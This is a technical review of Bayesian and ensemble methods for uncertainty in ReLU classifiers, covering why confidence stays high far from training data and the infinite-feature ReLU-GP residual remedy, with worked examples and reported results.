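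The training loss rewards each network in an ensemble for matching the labels, but not for differing from the others away from the training data. Weight decay also removes some of the differences. If a hidden unit is off for every training input, its outgoing weight keeps its prior variance in the exact posterior, but weight decay pulls that weight towards zero in every network.

An anchored ensemble addresses this by pulling each network's weights towards a separate random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. A weight that the data don't determine then ends up near a different value in each network.

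Fellaji and colleagues proposed another variant, conflictual loss, in 2024. It biases half of the networks towards class 1 and half towards class 2 by adding a fake label of the favoured class at every training input. Suppose a fake label counts for a tenth of a real one, and class 1 makes up 90% of the real labels at some input. The best probability for class 1 is then (0.9 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.91 in the half biased towards class 1 and 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 in the other. Both halves still predict class 1. They would predict different classes only where the true frequency of class 1 is between 0.45 and 0.55. Because the fake labels are at the training inputs, the loss imposes no extra disagreement far from the data.

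### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off each hidden unit with a fixed probability during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time and averages the results of many runs. It needs only one trained network, but each run uses a different random subset of its hidden units.

Two dropout passes disagree about the class far from the data only if the remaining units give slopes of opposite sign. Suppose 60 hidden units each add 1 to the slope, 40 each subtract 1, and dropout removes 30% of them. The average slope is 14 with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the slope is negative in about one pass in a thousand. With 6 units adding and 4 subtracting, the slope is negative in about 9% of passes. As a network gets wider with the same ratio between the two groups, the random removals increasingly cancel out and the disagreement disappears.

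The dropout rate also sets the amount of disagreement regardless of how much data there is. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an observation by Osband and colleagues that, in a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and regulariser, the predictive uncertainty does not shrink as the dataset grows.

### Mean-field variational inference

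Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions over the weights and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The mean-field version gives every weight its own independent Gaussian, so it has a mean and a variance to learn for each one. Training maximises

(average log-probability of the training labels) − KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the distribution over the weights, p is the prior and the KL divergence measures how far q is from p. The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the second keeps q from becoming narrower than the data justify.

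Assuming that the weights are independent can remove most of the variance in the directions that matter. If the posterior is Gaussian, the best mean-field fit has the same variances as the diagonal Laplace approximation. In the earlier example of two weights whose sum is well determined, this fit gives their difference a variance of 0.02 instead of 2. Along a ray where the two features grow with opposite signs, the standard deviation of the slope is then a tenth of what it should be.

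In the outer region, the variance of a mean-field classifier's logit still grows quadratically with distance, so its confidence normally approaches a limit below one. The classifier's best-documented failure occurs in the gaps between clusters of training data, which scaling an input outwards may not reach.

Foong and colleagues proved two theorems about the output variance of regression networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The first applies to mean-field Gaussians. If a line segment passes through the origin, the variance at any point on it that is closer to the origin than both endpoints is at most the sum of the variances at the endpoints. The same bound holds for a segment that runs parallel to a feature's axis and crosses the plane where that feature is zero, with distance measured to the plane instead of the origin. The second theorem applies to dropout that never drops inputs.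 The variance is then a convex function of the input, so at any point between two others it is at most the larger of their variances.

Therefore, if the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters that meet these conditions, it can be at most 0.02 halfway between them under a mean-field Gaussian and at most 0.01 under dropout. The theorems hold for every distribution in each family, so a better optimiser or another prior cannot raise these limits.

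The main step of the proof is short. For fixed first-layer weights, the variance of the output is

Σ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b),

where wᵢ is the outgoing weight of hidden unit i, aᵢ(x) is the unit's input and b is the final offset. Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, which makes it convex, and so is the sum. For dropout this finishes the proof, because the first layer is fixed. The mean-field theorem also has to account for the random first-layer weights, which is why its bound is weaker.

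The restriction does not apply when the weights are correlated. For example, the function max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) is a triangular bump that equals 1 at x = 0 and is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. Multiplying the whole bump by a random number with variance 1 makes the three outgoing weights vary together, and the output has variance 1 at the centre and 0 at both ends. If the weights had the same individual variances but were independent, the output variance would be 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. Without correlations, uncertainty introduced in the gap keeps growing on the other side of it.

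Foong and colleagues then checked whether the true posterior has this uncertainty between clusters. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in the plane, using mean-field variational inference and dropout, and compared the results with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide version of the same network. The two references gave almost identical results, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at the data. The mean-field and dropout networks were as confident in the gap as at the data, so their overconfidence there comes from the approximations rather than the Bayesian model.

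Foong and colleagues also proved that a second hidden layer removes this limit in theory. With either approximation, networks with two hidden layers can come as close as desired to any continuous mean and variance functions on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The theorem does not extend to infinite distance, and it does not show that training finds such weights. In their experiments it did not, and both methods often understated the standard deviation between the clusters by a factor of ten, with one hidden layer or more. Variational training that started from weights with the right uncertainty in the gap still removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least part of the cause.

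*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found more benefit from depth. A mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units showed significant uncertainty between clusters, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while a network with one layer showed little. The two results differ in degree, but both show that mean-field networks are overconfident in the gap. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the linearised Laplace approximation did far better there, but tested it only with tanh units because ReLUs caused problems with the linearisation.

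Foong and colleagues tested both kinds of region together in active learning, where a model chooses which points to have labelled next. They used a dataset of 11,934 measurements with 14 features, started with 5 labelled points and added the point with the highest predicted variance 50 times. With exact inference in the infinitely wide network, the test error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. With mean-field inference in a one-layer network, it was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices. Predicting the average every time gives an error near 1. The one-layer mean-field model chose too many points far from the origin and none from some clusters near it. With four layers, the mean-field model's choices were about as good as random ones.

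### Gaussians fitted to the training path

SWAG, which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, fits a Gaussian over the network's weights with little computation beyond ordinary training. After ordinary training, it keeps training with a fairly large step size and records the weights at intervals. The Gaussian takes its mean from the average of the recorded weights and its covariance from their spread. SWAG stores the covariance as a diagonal plus a few directions taken from the most recent recordings.

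Because SWAG produces a Gaussian over the weights, the logit's variance generally grows like δ² and the limits derived for such distributions apply. However, SWAG estimates the variance of each weight from how much it moves during training. A weight that has no effect on the training predictions receives no gradient from the labels, and weight decay shrinks it steadily towards zero, after which its recorded values hardly vary. SWAG therefore gives this weight almost no variance, whereas the exact posterior would keep the full prior variance because the data contain no information about it.

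This argument is based on how the method works, and it needs testing. Grefsrud and colleagues list SWAG among the well-known methods they left out of their comparison.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weight vectors from the posterior itself. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, simulates its movement in many small steps, and accepts or rejects its final position. The acceptance rule corrects for errors in the simulation, so the draws follow the true posterior if the procedure runs long enough.

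A single draw from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can require as much computation as tens of thousands of passes through the training data. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips for networks of practical size, including a 20-layer image classifier. The paper presents HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and does not recommend it for everyday use.

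Their checks suggest that the draws represented the posterior's predictions well. If separate runs cover the same distribution, the variation between runs should add little to the variation within each. This held for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, although some individual weights still differed a lot between runs. Deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions about as closely as a stochastic sampler that needs less computation, and more closely than standard variational inference. This suggests that ensembles can approximate the Bayesian average on the inputs tested, but it is not evidence about inputs δx with large δ.

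The voting limit also applies to HMC, because each draw from a ReLU network's posterior is itself a ReLU network. The main image classifier in this study used Swish units because they are smooth, which lets HMC accept more of its proposed moves. Swish units are not piecewise affine, so the theorem about piecewise affine functions does not strictly cover that classifier.

Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC detected OOD inputs well but generalised surprisingly badly when the test data had shifted. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the classifier averaged over HMC samples had an accuracy of 44%, compared with 69% for the MAP network. On ordinary test images, the averaged classifier was more accurate than the MAP network by more than 5 percentage points.

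*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black. During training, the first-layer weights attached to these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the labels contain no information about them. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is the same as their prior. Each HMC sample therefore gives them random values, while weight decay sets them to zero in the MAP network. If fog or noise brightens the corners of a test image, the change has no effect on the MAP network but adds a large random number to each hidden unit's input in the sampled networks.

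Averaging doesn't cancel these random numbers, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero. A hidden unit with input 1 outputs 1, but adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 to the input raises its average output to 4.5. The deeper layers then receive features unlike those in training. On foggy or brightened MNIST digits, an HMC classifier with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

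The same randomness lowers confidence far from the data. A weight that keeps its prior variance makes the sampled networks disagree wherever its input is no longer zero. This disagreement is useful when an image shows something the network has never seen, but it causes errors on foggy digits that would otherwise be classified correctly. The accuracy tests in the second paper measure only these errors, so they don't contradict the good OOD detection in the first paper.

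Those weights affect the asymptotic confidence only along some rays. Multiplying an MNIST digit by δ leaves its black corners at zero, so the random weights attached to them have no effect on the logits. In a noise image, the corner pixels are nonzero and grow with δ, so the same weights add variance to the logits. Tests that scale noise images can therefore give lower confidence than tests that scale digits, even with an exact posterior.

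Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with a small variance in the first-layer directions that the training data don't use. This prior improved accuracy under distribution shift, but it would also reduce disagreement between networks along rays in those directions, which could raise confidence far from the data.

### Uncertainty that settles at a fixed level

Ulmer and Cinà argue that the uncertainty from averaging methods stops changing with distance from the training data. They let one feature of the input grow while the others stay fixed, and consider K networks, which may come from an ensemble, dropout or a variational distribution. The input eventually stays in one outer region of each network, where that network's logits are Vx + a. Their main assumption is that none of the K matrices V contains a zero, so every logit keeps changing as the feature grows.

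Under this assumption, their Theorem 1 concludes that four measures of uncertainty converge to fixed values:

- the confidence of the averaged prediction;
- the variance of the class probabilities across networks;
- the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual networks.

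The proof is based on the gradient of each measure with respect to the input. Far from the training data, changes in the logits hardly affect the softmax output, so the gradient of each network's class probabilities tends to zero. The length of an average of gradients is at most the average of their lengths, so the gradient of the averaged prediction also tends to zero. By the chain rule, so do the gradients of the other measures.

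A vanishing gradient does not prove convergence. For example, the gradient of log δ goes to zero as δ grows, but log δ increases without bound. For a finite set of networks, counting votes does prove convergence, because each network's probabilities converge, so any continuous function of them does too.

If 17 of 20 networks predict class 1 far from the data and the rest predict class 2, the ensemble's confidence tends to 0.85, the variance to 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13 and the entropy to 0.42. The mutual information also tends to 0.42, because each network's confidence tends to 1 and its entropy to zero. Mutual information can separate disagreement between networks from label noise near the data, but in this limit it provides no information beyond the entropy.

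Ulmer and Cinà also tested Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary ensemble and an anchored ensemble on the half-moons data, with 500 training points. Dropout and the ordinary ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty, as the single network did. With dropout, mutual information was correctly low near the training data, but also in a band extending well beyond them. The ordinary ensemble reduced this band, and the anchored ensemble almost removed it. This fits the idea that networks need a source of disagreement that the training loss cannot remove, though the plots cover only one toy dataset. Ulmer and Cinà also tried a mean-field network, but left it out because an extensive search found no settings that worked.

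Their mathematical results are compatible with those of Kristiadi and colleagues, even though their conclusion that averaging methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs seems to contradict the claim that a little Bayesian inference fixes overconfidence. Their theorem states that the uncertainty settles at a constant, and Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound on where the confidence settles. Neither theorem determines whether the confidence settles low enough to be useful.

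Even if confidence levels off at a constant far from the training data, it can still be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, provided the constant is clearly below the confidence on familiar ones. In Kristiadi and colleagues' ten-class tests with last-layer Laplace, the CIFAR-10 network was far less confident on scaled noise than on photographs, so a threshold between the two would work well. The MNIST network was more confident on the noise than on digits, so no such threshold exists. Both results are consistent with Ulmer and Cinà's theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that detection must fail in general. It does rule out using the score to measure distance, because an input ten times as far away gets practically the same score. Ulmer and Cinà list Kristiadi and colleagues' approach among the promising directions for future work.

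### Six methods on data with known probabilities

A 2025 comparison by Grefsrud and colleagues gives direct evidence of the constant's value for several of these schemes. The two classes in their synthetic data overlap so much that even a classifier using the true probabilities would be right only about 74% of the time. The neural networks had three hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and were trained on between 250 and 10,000 points. The table describes their predictions far outside the data, with uncertainty measured by the standard deviation of the class probability.

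| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Class probability far away | Uncertainty far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 20 random starts | About 1 | About 0, with one noisy exception |
| Conflictual loss | 20 networks, half biased towards each class | About 1 | About 0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 200 passes, 30% of units off | About 1 | About 0 |
| Evidential learning | One network that outputs a distribution | Noisy, around 0.9, in the first dataset; about 1 in the second | Mostly about 0; rises with more training data in one test |
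| Gaussian process | A prior over functions | About 0.5 | High |
| Dirichlet process mixture | A prior over the joint distribution of inputs and labels | About 0.5 with little data, then drifting towards 1 | High |

If each network is certain of a class, a standard deviation of zero means that all the networks predict the same class. Unanimous predictions from 20 networks in one direction would still be compatible with 14% of networks in the underlying distribution predicting a different class. But ensembles of 5 and 50 gave similar results, and 200 dropout passes also agreed, so the small number of networks is not the main explanation for the agreement. Almost all the networks that these schemes produced extended the same trend.

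The exception was the ensemble trained on 5,000 points of the first dataset, whose uncertainty far from the training data was nonzero and extremely noisy. Grefsrud and colleagues consider it unusual for networks in a well-trained ensemble to diverge like this. They also tried 81 combinations of settings for each type of ensemble. Some, mostly with small networks, gave less extreme probabilities or more uncertainty far away, but these networks also tended to perform worse on ordinary test data.

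Evidential learning instead trains one network to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. The parameter for each class is 1 + ln(1 + eᶠ), where f is the logit, so it is close to 1 for a very negative logit and close to 1 + f for a large positive one. Since the logits of a ReLU network change linearly far from the data, there are three typical outcomes with two classes.

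| Logits far away | Probability of class 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and −50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| −50 and −50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Only the last outcome is properly uncertain. In the other two, the total evidence grows with distance from the training data, even though no data lie there, and the distribution keeps narrowing.

For a third dataset, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so the input contained no information about the label. With suitable settings, evidential learning correctly returned a probability of 0.5 far from the data, but with an uncertainty close to zero. The probabilities from the ensembles and the dropout network varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. A ReLU network fitted to random labels still has a nonzero slope in most directions, and even a tiny slope leads to certainty far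 enough from the data.

Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units did not reliably solve the problem. Tanh outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the networks' logits cannot grow without limit, and their probabilities levelled off at around 0.8. The uncertainty of both types of ensemble increased with distance in the second dataset when there were at least 1,000 training points, but showed no clear increase in the first. Even where it rose, it remained much lower than that of the two nonparametric models at radii of 80 to 120.

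The nonparametric models also had problems. The mixture model's predicted probability drifted towards 1 with more data, probably because of a numerical error, since its prior implies a probability of 0.5 where there are no data. On the dataset with identical classes, the Gaussian process's predicted probability stayed near 0.5, but its fitted variance shrank towards zero, and its uncertainty shrank too.

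The study did not test Laplace approximations, variational inference or HMC, so its results don't show how well those methods work far from the data. The Gaussian process differs from all the averaged ReLU networks in that its mean logit returns to zero far from the training points, which gives a class probability of 0.5 whatever the variance. The mean logit of a finite ReLU network normally keeps growing.

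## Infinitely many ReLU features and uniform confidence

The mean logit of a ReLU network grows in proportion to δ, so the network's confidence can fall to 1/K only if the variance of the logits grows faster than δ². If the variance grows like δᵖ, the sigmoid's argument z in the probit formula scales as δ^(1 − p/2). This is constant for p = 2, the rate for any Gaussian over the weights of a finite network. For p = 3, z scales as 1/√δ, which goes to zero.

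### Infinite width is not enough

Suppose a network has one hidden layer and no offsets, and its weights are drawn from Gaussians with mean zero, where the variance of the outgoing weights is inversely proportional to the number of hidden units. The output at each input is then a sum of independent terms, one for each hidden unit. As the number of units goes to infinity, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between its values at x and x′.

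For ReLU units, the limit has the first-order arc-cosine kernel. It belongs to a family that Cho and Saul introduced in 2009, and *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) describes these kernels as mimicking a large network with random Gaussian weights. In the notation of *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the first-order kernel is

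k(x, x′) = (σ²/2π) ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ ((π − θ) cos θ + sin θ),

where θ is the angle between x and x′. At x′ = x the angle is zero and the variance is σ²‖x‖²/2, so multiplying x by δ multiplies the variance by δ². The kernel averages over infinitely many units, but the squared output of each one grows no faster than δ², so neither does the average.

Adding layers or offsets doesn't change how fast the variance grows. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the kernel for deeper ReLU networks. At x′ = x, each layer multiplies the previous layer's variance by a constant and adds another constant, so the variance remains quadratic.

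Training data doesn't change this either. Without offsets, f(δx) = δf(x) holds for every function in the posterior, as it does for a finite network. If the logit at some x has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 3 along the whole ray. For a Gaussian logit, the confidence then tends to Φ(3) = 0.9987 as δ grows, even though the network is infinitely wide and the inference is exact.

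The variance of higher-order arc-cosine kernels grows faster, but these kernels correspond to units that output a power of max(0, z). In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2021), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig reject them as less natural for ReLU networks and propose a kernel built from ordinary ReLUs.

### Exact inference need not track distance

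D'Angelo and Henning argue that Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee high uncertainty where data are missing. Their thought experiment has only two hypotheses, g and h, which disagree at every input. Data from a small region can establish that g is right. The posterior then puts all its probability on g, so uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including in regions without data.

Whether uncertainty rises away from the data therefore depends on the prior over functions. For a Gaussian process with regression labels, the posterior variance at x is k(x, x) minus a sum of terms, each containing the covariance between x and one training input. With the RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), k(x, x) is the same everywhere and the covariances are close to zero unless x is near a training input, so the variance is low near the data and high elsewhere. With the arc-cosine kernel, k(x, x) depends on the length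 of x, and each covariance depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them instead of the distance between them.

With σ² = 2, the prior variance at x is ‖x‖². After a single noiseless observation at (1, 0), the posterior variance at (100, 0) is exactly zero, because without offsets every function in the prior is proportional to distance from the origin along the ray through both points. At (0, 1), which is far closer to the observation, the posterior variance is 0.90.

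D'Angelo and Henning computed exact posteriors for 20 points from two clusters in the plane. Uncertainty followed the location of the data with the RBF kernel but not with the infinitely wide ReLU network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite networks gave results similar to those of the infinite networks, even at moderate widths. On a second dataset of two concentric rings, the ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings.

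On images, however, the ReLU kernel was a good detector. The tests used pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, and scored each input by the standard deviation of the output. A one-layer ReLU kernel detected pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.979 for an RBF kernel with length scale 5. For the other eight digits, the ReLU kernel had an AUROC of 0.884 and the RBF kernel 0.892. D'Angelo and Henning suggest that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images, so a kernel that tracks it has little advantage on them.

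### Kinks spread out to infinity

The 2021 remedy depends on where the ReLUs bend. In one dimension, the unit max(0, x − c) is zero up to its kink at c and then rises with slope 1. Take n such units with kinks evenly spaced between 0 and C, and give each an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero and variance σ²C/n. The variance of their weighted sum at x is σ²C/n times the sum of the squared unit outputs. As n goes to infinity this becomes an integral, and for x between 0 and C it equals

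∫₀ˣ σ²(x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

The covariance between x and a larger x′ is the cubic spline kernel, σ²x²(3x′ − x)/6. It doesn't depend on C as long as C lies beyond both points, so C can go to infinity as well.

Letting C go to infinity is essential because, beyond the last kink, the variance's growth approaches the quadratic rate of an ordinary network, even with infinitely many units between 0 and C. If σ² = 1 and the kinks stop at C = 10, the variance is 333 at x = 10 and 9.9 million at x = 1,000. If the kinks continued indefinitely, it would be 333 million at x = 1,000. An ordinary wide network with Gaussian offsets does have some kinks far out, but these belong to units with small input weights, which contribute little.

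Each kink changes the slope of the function by a small random amount, so the slope follows a random walk whose variance after a distance x is σ²x. The process therefore adds uncertainty about whether the function stays linear beyond the data, which the posterior of a finite network mostly lacks.

The cubic rate can also hold with finitely many units in each interval. In *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes*, Parhi, Bohra and colleagues (2024) scatter kinks uniformly at random over the whole input space, so any bounded region contains a random but finite number of them. They prove that the resulting random functions are self-similar with Hurst exponent 3/2, so multiplying the inputs by δ multiplies the covariances by δ³. These functions are not Gaussian processes, but if the weights are Gaussian with variance inversely proportional to the density of kinks, they converge to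 a Gaussian process as that density grows.

So far the spline kernel is zero for negative x. Adding a mirror image built from the units max(0, −x − c) makes the variance σ²|x|³/3 on both sides. For inputs with N features, *An Infinite-Feature Extension* averages the two-sided kernel over the features:

k(x, x) = (σ²/3N) Σ |xᵢ|³.

The average is positive for every input except the origin, whereas a product over features would be zero whenever any feature was zero. However, the average treats directions unequally. With 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a vector of length 1 spread evenly over all of them gets 1/28 of the variance of one that lies along a single feature. The construction of Parhi and colleagues avoids this because its covariances don't change when the input space rotates.

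### Adding the process to a trained network

The method, ReLU-GP residual, adds an independent random function from this Gaussian process to each logit of a trained network. The random function is zero at the origin and tiny close to it. If no feature of x or x′ exceeds ε in size, their covariance is at most σ²ε³/3. (The paper's Lemma 1 limits the squared length of the inputs to ε instead, which yields only ε^1.5 and not the ε³ it claims, but the covariance is still small near the origin.)

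Centring and scaling the inputs puts the training data near the origin, where the added function hardly affects the logits. The training labels therefore contain almost no information about the function, and its posterior is approximately its prior. Adding the function leaves each logit's mean unchanged and increases its variance by k(x, x). The network needs no retraining, and with two classes its decision boundary stays the same.

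*An Infinite-Feature Extension* reaches the same result less directly. It treats the network's posterior as a prior, conditions on the training data a second time, and argues that the resulting correction to the variance is negligible if the network is nearly certain at the training inputs. But the correction can be large even then. With one training input, the correction at x is ρ² times the network's variance at x, where ρ is the correlation between the logits at x and at the training input. Omitting the correction is still right because the data should count only once, and doing so doesn't change the limit because the correction grows no faster than δ².

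### Why the limit is uniform

Theorem 4 in the paper covers any number of classes, K. Under a linearised network and the generalised probit formula, the probability of every class at δx tends to 1/K as δ grows, for any x other than the origin.

In the outer region, the mean logit of class k is a linear function of δ. Its variance is a quadratic function of δ plus δ³k(x, x), where k(x, x) is positive. The generalised probit formula divides the mean by the square root of a quantity that grows like δ³, so each scaled logit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√δ. As the scaled logits approach zero, the softmax probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K. The proof also covers ties and flat regions, because the scaled logit shrinks faster when the mean grows more slowly.

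The generalised probit formula can be far from the true average, but here both have the same limit. As δ grows, the network's own logits divided by δ^1.5 tend to zero for every weight vector, leaving K independent Gaussians with the same variance. The softmax then gives nearly all the probability to the class with the largest logit. Each class is equally likely to have the largest logit, so the average probability of each class tends to 1/K.

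This second argument also works for a MAP network with no weight posterior, because the uniform limit comes entirely from the added process. The distribution over the network's weights matters only at moderate distances from the training data.

In the running example, the slope has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the process adds variance 0.01δ³ (σ² = 0.03 in one dimension). The table gives the probit confidence.

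| Scale factor | Without the added process | With the added process |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Confidence still rises at first, peaks at 0.95 around δ = 8, and then falls slowly. For large δ, z is about 32/√δ, so z halves each time δ quadruples. Confidence falls to 0.55 at a δ of about 25,000 and to 0.51 at about 640,000.

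A larger σ² makes confidence fall at a smaller δ. Multiplying the added variance by 100 makes confidence reach 0.58 at δ = 100 instead of δ = 10,000, and lowers confidence at δ = 1 from 0.84 to 0.82. Confidence becomes uniform in the limit for any positive σ², but σ² determines whether it is low at distances that matter.

### Using the hidden layers

A kernel on the raw inputs has little effect near the training data, and an image whose pixel values are close to those of the training images can still produce unusual features in the hidden layers. *An Infinite-Feature Extension* therefore also applies the kernel to each hidden layer, with a separate σ² for each, and adds up the variances. In the outer region, the hidden features at δx change linearly with δ, so the total variance still grows like δ³.

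To classify an input, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Run the network once with its mean weights and record the features of every layer.
2. Standardise the features with the means and standard deviations from the training data, and compute the total kernel variance.
3. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and run the network with it.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with the kernel variance to each logit, and apply the softmax.
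5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and average the probabilities.

This requires one more pass through the network than ordinary sampling, plus one kernel evaluation per layer and a few random numbers. Unlike standard Gaussian process inference, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, it doesn't compare the input with individual training examples.

Choosing each σ² by marginal likelihood would take a lot of computation, so the paper tunes them on 2,000 images split off from the test set. One objective uses only the probabilities of the correct labels. The other also rewards near-uniform predictions on noise images, which are made by shuffling the pixels of images from the dataset, then blurring them and rescaling their contrast.

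For CIFAR-10, tuning with the noise images raises the input layer's σ² from 0.0036, its value with the labels alone, to 47. Far from the data, z depends on the product σ²δ, so the input layer alone would lower confidence to a given level at about 1/13,000 of the distance.

### Results far from the data and on ordinary images

The main experiments add the process to last-layer Laplace classifiers. For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, confidence on scaled test images fell to the uniform value at a fairly small scale factor, much faster than in the running example. Confidence on the unscaled images changed little.

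Another test used other weight posteriors and noise images multiplied by 2,000. On SVHN, the average confidence fell from 63.4% to 27.5% with a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation, and from 50.2% to 27.5% with SWAG. Each prediction averaged only ten draws, and with so few, the top class would get 27.5% on average by chance even if all ten classes were equally likely. The true averaged confidence may therefore well have been the uniform 10%.

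Every σ² in this test was 10⁻¹⁰, so the input layer would add at most a few units of variance to each logit, even for inputs scaled to 2,000 times their original size. The hidden layers therefore probably produced most of the reduction.

In a regression test on wine data, the process raised the predicted standard deviation of a last-layer Laplace network only from 0.126 to 0.129 on familiar inputs, but from 24 to 1,949 on random inputs multiplied by 2,000.

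For OOD images of ordinary size, the paper reports the FPR@95 in percent. Lower values are better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With added process, tuned on labels | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With added process, tuned on labels and noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

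The paper describes these figures as averages over five OOD datasets, but its separate results for the five datasets give different averages. On MNIST, the average is 29.8 for last-layer Laplace and 4.3 for the noise-tuned version. On CIFAR-10, the averages are 32.9 and 27.2. A sixth dataset missing from the detailed results could explain the discrepancy. The improvement is about the same size either way.

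Most of the large gain on MNIST is on one kind of input, uniform noise images. Last-layer Laplace accepted 99.7% of them, and the added process reduced this to zero, even when it was tuned without noise images. On handwritten letters, which resemble digits, the rate fell only from 23.3% to 21.7%.

The CIFAR-100 results show the same pattern. With noise tuning, the rate fell from 58.6% to 38.7% on clothing images and from 47.0% to 29.6% on uniform noise. On the three sets of colour photographs it rose slightly, for example from 77.4% to 79.7% on SVHN. The method therefore helps most with inputs that look least like the training images and does little for unfamiliar photographs.

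### The cost in calibration

Accuracy hardly changed in these experiments. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 99.4% to 99.1%. Calibration on familiar images worsened more, as the calibration errors (in percent) show.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 5.4 | 13.9 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 14.0 | 2.8 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| With added process, tuned on labels | 15.8 | 3.6 | 13.1 | 5.7 |
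| With added process, tuned on labels and noise | 19.6 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

After noise tuning, the calibration error more than quadrupled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 classifier became underconfident, with a mean confidence of 62.8% and an accuracy of 76.6%. *An Infinite-Feature Extension* calls the calibration after tuning slightly worse, which is fair for SVHN but understates the change on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

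The tuned values may explain this. With standardised pixels, an input-layer σ² of 47 adds a variance of roughly 20 to every logit, even on an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph. Leaving the process's prior unchanged assumes that the process is negligible near the data, which is no longer true at that size. Each layer has only one σ², so changing it scales the variance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs by the same factor.

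Tuning on natural photographs instead of noise did not solve the problem, as the calibration error on CIFAR-10 rose to 20.3%. The paper says this choice further improves OOD detection, but its results support this only for SVHN and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the FPR@95 rose from 24.2% to 39.5%, about the same as the MAP network's.

Users who care most about familiar inputs can tune on labels alone, as the paper recommends. This keeps calibration close to that of last-layer Laplace, but on CIFAR-10 it barely lowers the FPR@95, from 29.8% to 29.6%.

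### Prior assumptions and evidence

The prior, not the training data, determines the cubic rate at which the added variance grows, and the uniform limit would be the same for any training set. Adding Gaussian noise with variance δ³ to the logits by hand would also produce this limit.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension* presents the process as uncertainty that a finite network leaves out. On this view, the unknown function could have kinks anywhere, and the network has finitely many only because nobody can train infinitely many. The training data contain no information about kinks beyond the data, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior for those kinks unchanged, as it does for the outgoing weight of a hidden unit that is off for every training input.

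The added variance is therefore legitimate Bayesian reasoning under a prior in which new kinks keep appearing at a constant rate. This doesn't justify choosing that prior over one with finitely many kinks. The data could provide some evidence about the rate, since a function that bends often within the range of the data suggests a larger σ². Choosing σ² by marginal likelihood would use this evidence, and tuning it on labels is a rough substitute. Tuning it on noise images instead encodes the user's wish for low confidence on such images.

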